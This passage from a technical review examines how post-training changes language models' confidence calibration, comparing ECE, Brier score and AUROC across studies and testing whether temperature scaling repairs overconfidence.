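| After GRPO | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The order of the three ECEs was the same with 11, 15 and 32 bins. This is weak evidence of a real loss, because the calculations for all three bin counts use the same answers and so share their chance errors. The difference of 0.006 between the first and last rows is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and Sahoo estimates that detecting it would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. "Collapse" is a strong word for a change this small. The starting model could also already follow instructions and correct users' mistakes, so the study does not compare a base model with its tuned version.

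The intervals are still a useful guide to precision. With 1,000 questions, each is about 0.05 wide. A rise of 0.20, such as Proskurina and colleagues found for Mistral-7B on MMLU, would be clear at that sample size, but a rise of 0.01 or 0.02 would not.

Proper scoring rules avoid bins, but they measure more than calibration. Kumar and colleagues note that the Brier score is the sum of squared calibration error and a term for how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.70 in every answer and is right 70% of the time, while its tuned version has a confidence of 1.00 and is right 80% of the time. ECE rises from 0 to 0.20, but the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.20 because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of calibration. Both can also get worse, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 70B with P(True) and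 the answer in the assistant's turn.

Calibration error can also improve while confidence becomes less useful. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compare Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version with further RLHF. They measure confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agree. RMS calibration error, computed with 20 equal-width bins, falls from 0.365 to 0.325 after RLHF, a small apparent improvement. But AUROC falls from 0.591 to 0.498, so the confidence no longer helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. Both changes are imprecisely estimated because there were only 200 questions, and it is unclear whether the starting model was a base model.

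None of these studies shows a published loss of calibration disappearing when only the bins change. This would be nearly impossible for the largest losses. On GPQA, the tuned Gemma 3 models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than 0.5, so their ECE would be above 0.5 with any bins. Their base models had ECEs of 0.046 to 0.077. If those values came from ten equal-width bins, which can hide at most 0.10 of calibration error, the base models' true errors would still be below 0.18.

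Calibration losses of one or two hundredths are much less reliable, because a different set of bins or another sample of questions could easily reverse them.

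## Whether rescaling the confidence removes the loss

If a tuned model stays overconfident whatever the prompt, confidence measure or metric, post-training has changed the model itself. The change may still be easy to repair if training only stretched the confidence scale, so that an answer the base model gave 60% now gets 95% and one it gave 50% now gets 90%. The answers are still ranked in the same order, so anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can shrink the scale again. But if training destroyed information about which answers are right, rescaling cannot restore it.

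### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T before the softmax:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here p_i is the original probability of option i. For example, suppose a question's four options have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. With T = 2.5, the exponent is 0.4, and the four powers are 0.959, 0.302, 0.246 and 0.209. Dividing each by their sum gives rescaled probabilities of 0.56, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12. Evaluators usually fit T on held-out questions, choosing the value that gives the correct answers the highest total log-probability.

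The model's chosen answer never changes, because dividing all the logits by a positive number leaves the largest one largest. Accuracy therefore stays the same. The ranking of questions by confidence can change slightly, because the new top probability also depends on how the model spread the rest:

| | Original probabilities | Top probability at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.38 |
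| Question 2 | 0.58, 0.40, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.44 |

Question 1 starts with the higher confidence and ends with the lower. With only two options such a swap is impossible.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so temperature scaling hardly affects it. Measuring both ECE and AUROC can therefore separate the two explanations. If tuning only stretched the confidence scale, a suitable temperature should restore a low ECE, and the tuned model's AUROC should be about as high as the base model's.

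### The case for a stretched scale

The best-known evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who largely corrected the calibration curves of their RLHF models by using the same temperature, T = 2.5, on all their tests. A single temperature adds no information about individual questions, so if the corrected confidences still vary and match accuracy, that information must already have been in the tuned model's probabilities.

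The RLHF objective, whose solution makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), shows when this repair would be exact. Suppose the reward r happened to be k times the logarithm of π_ref, so that training favoured whatever the model already found likely. Then

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot e^{(k/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+k/\beta}$$

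and a temperature of 1 + k/β would recover the original model exactly. With β = 0.1 and k = 0.15, that temperature is 2.5. Real rewards also depend on content and style, so a single temperature can at best undo part of the change.

Newer models show the pattern that stretching confidence towards 0 and 1 would produce. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. It measured confidence by normalised label probabilities in classification tasks, and in the other tasks by the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its own answer was correct. Confidence fell towards 0 where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level. A higher temperature would pull both extremes back towards the middle. However, the comparison includes no base models, so it cannot show that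 tuning caused the stretching.

### Different tasks need different temperatures

He et al. tested the idea on Llama-2-Chat 70B. For each of seven tasks, they looked for the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model. This temperature measures how much sharper the tuned model's probabilities are than the base model's, regardless of which answers are correct. For each task, they put five questions in all 120 possible orders. The first four questions in each prompt were solved examples, and they compared the two models on the fifth.

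| Task | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 1.25 |
| HellaSwag | 1.29 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1.33 |
| MMLU | 2.27 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 2.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 3.62 |

If post-training had stretched the scale equally for every kind of question, these temperatures would all be about the same. In the four-option example above, the top probability of 0.90 would become 0.82 at the lowest temperature and 0.46 at the highest. A user who sees 90% from the tuned model therefore needs to know what kind of question it is before correcting the figure. Some of the spread may be noise, since there are only five questions and reordering them adds no new ones, but noise alone probably doesn't explain a threefold difference.

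The same problem appears within MMLU. He and colleagues report the ECE for each of its 57 subjects after several corrections, which give these unweighted averages:

| Correction | Average ECE | Subjects with a higher ECE than before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | – |
| T fitted to five correct answers per subject | 0.150 | 23 |
| T = 2.5 for every subject | 0.112 | 15 |
| T fitted to the base model on five questions per subject | 0.096 | 8 |

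On average, T = 2.5 removes more than a third of the error. It helps most where the tuned model was most overconfident. In professional law, ECE falls from 0.313 to 0.077. But ECE rises from 0.065 to 0.178 in marketing and from 0.072 to 0.235 in jurisprudence. A temperature above 1 can only lower the confidence in the chosen answer, so the new error in these two subjects must be underconfidence. Rescaling makes calibration worse in all 12 subjects where ECE started below 0.11, and in only 3 of the other 45.

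Fitting T to five labelled questions does worse than using T = 2.5 everywhere, because a model might by chance get all five right, or only two. The last method in the table works best because it uses the base model's probabilities, which are more reliable and carry more information per question than a mark of right or wrong. However, it requires access to the base model and assumes that the base model is well calibrated on the task.

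Much of the average ECE of 0.096 that remains after the best correction could be sampling error. MMLU's smallest subjects have only 100 test questions, and with ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.11 on a test of that size by chance alone. Tuning that stretched the confidence scale by different amounts in different subjects explains this model's results better than a general loss of information does.

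Some recent models have needed far larger corrections. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions in a task with images, at an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 53%. The best temperature was 16.5:

| | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.973 | 0.531 |
| ECE | 0.442 | 0.157 |
| Brier score | 0.439 | 0.271 |
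| AUROC | 0.644 | 0.623 |

Temperature scaling removed the overconfidence on average, and the small fall in AUROC is not statistically significant. But with ten bins and this sample size, chance would explain an ECE of only about 0.05, so the individual confidences were still far from accurate. Assigning 53% confidence to every decision would also have given a better Brier score, 0.249. GPT-4.1's probabilities contained some information about which placements were right, but rescaling them with a single temperature could not make them useful estimates. Without the base model's probabilities, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether post-training caused the poor calibration.

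The right temperature also depends on the model. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescales two models' yes-or-no answers to questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered both ECE and the Brier score for Gemma-31B, but had less effect on Qwen2.5-72B, which was better calibrated throughout.

Stated confidence can need even stronger rescaling. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats the logarithms of a model's stated probabilities as logits. For a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the best temperature on MedQA's medical questions was about 47.9. The model's stated confidences ranged from 0.5 to 1.0, and rescaling compressed them to between 0.50 and 0.62. Rescaling did not change their order, so letting the model skip its least confident answers worked no better than before.

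Each of these newer temperatures comes from a single task. They show how far confidence can differ from accuracy in recent models, but not whether one temperature would work across many subjects, which He and colleagues tested with Llama 2.

### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong answers

Even when no single temperature restores calibration, a tuned model's confidence may still help identify its mistakes. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 14 chat models. Each model answered up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, with two prompt wordings and no solved examples. The team measured confidence as the raw probability of the answer letter the model wrote.

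Most of the models were clearly overconfident. But for the ten most accurate, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, test and wording. More accurate models also tended to separate them better, as measured by AUROC (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error (−0.21, p = 0.47).

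Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 marked questions. A right answer earned one point, an abstention none and a wrong answer minus two. The table gives points per 100 questions for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score, always answering | Score with abstention | Questions skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
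| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | −25.1 | 7.7 | 67% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 10% |

Falcon's large improvement means little, because a model that never answers scores zero. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo are a more useful comparison. GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly less accurate, but its confidence was better at identifying its mistakes, and with abstention it scored 11 points more. Confidence also identifies mistakes less well on some tests. On WinoGrande, which asks whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to, the average AUROC was only 0.579, although accuracy was about the same as on HellaSwag.

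Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results support the claim that the information survives in the better models. But they tested no base models, so they cannot show how much of it was lost. Mixtral's AUROC of 0.616, for example, might be close to its base model's or far below it.

In Xie and colleagues' results on CommonsenseQA, the tuned GLM-4 9B and Qwen3 4B were similarly good at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.833 and 0.803), but their calibration differed widely (ECEs of 0.025 and 0.196). A poor ECE in a tuned model is therefore little evidence that its confidence has stopped being informative.

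Few studies directly compare AUROC before and after tuning, and their results conflict. Cox and colleagues found that tuning lowered the AUROC of Llama 2 7B, and that paraphrasing the questions recovered about half of the loss. Temperature scaling could not have recovered that much, because it hardly changes how answers rank by confidence. But Cruz and colleagues found that the AUROC of Mixtral 8x22B's stated probabilities of employment was higher after tuning.

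Xie and colleagues trained the same starting model, Qwen3-4B, with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same data. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows what further training does to a tuned model. Average AUROC over the seven tasks was 0.806 at the start, 0.879 after SFT, 0.809 after GRPO and 0.785 after DPO. GRPO made practically no difference to AUROC and DPO lowered it by only 0.021, although the paper describes both as degrading the reliability of confidence.

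SFT also cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Temperature scaling might have achieved much of that reduction, but it could not have raised AUROC. The training data covered all seven tasks and included examples of the model judging its own answers, so the model could learn which kinds of questions it tended to get wrong. The higher AUROC may therefore come from new information about these tasks rather than from recovering information that reinforcement learning had destroyed.

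### When calibration improves and ranking gets worse

A lower calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee a better ranking, as measured by AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests supervised training intended to improve the confidence that reasoning models state. The training improved calibration, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612 on tests outside the training domain. Both measures could improve when this training was followed by reinforcement learning that also rewarded good confidence estimates. On one set of maths problems, adding the supervised stage before such reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.291 to 0.088 and raised AUROC from 0.636 to 0.760.

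Matta and colleagues found a more extreme case when they compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron. Calibration error fell slightly after further RLHF, but AUROC dropped from 0.591 to 0.498.

The starting model in this comparison was probably already tuned. The paper lists no base Llama among its models, and the calibration error and AUROC it gives for "Llama-3.1-70B" are identical to those in its results table for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a tuned model. If those are the same measurements, the comparison concerns the effect of more preference tuning on an assistant, not the effect of tuning a base model, and some of the change may come from the difference between Llama 3.1 and 3.3.

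The drop in AUROC could also easily be due to chance. If a model answered about 40 of the 200 questions correctly, the standard error of its AUROC would be roughly 0.05.

Even taken at face value, the lower calibration error would not make Nemotron's confidence more useful. Its AUROC of 0.498 is about what a model would have if it gave every answer the same confidence. If a user discarded Nemotron's least confident answers, the remaining ones would be about as likely to be wrong as those discarded. Discarding answers would help a little with the starting model, which has an AUROC of 0.591. The user could also lower that model's calibration error without further training, by using some marked questions to rescale its confidence, and discarding answers would still help as much.
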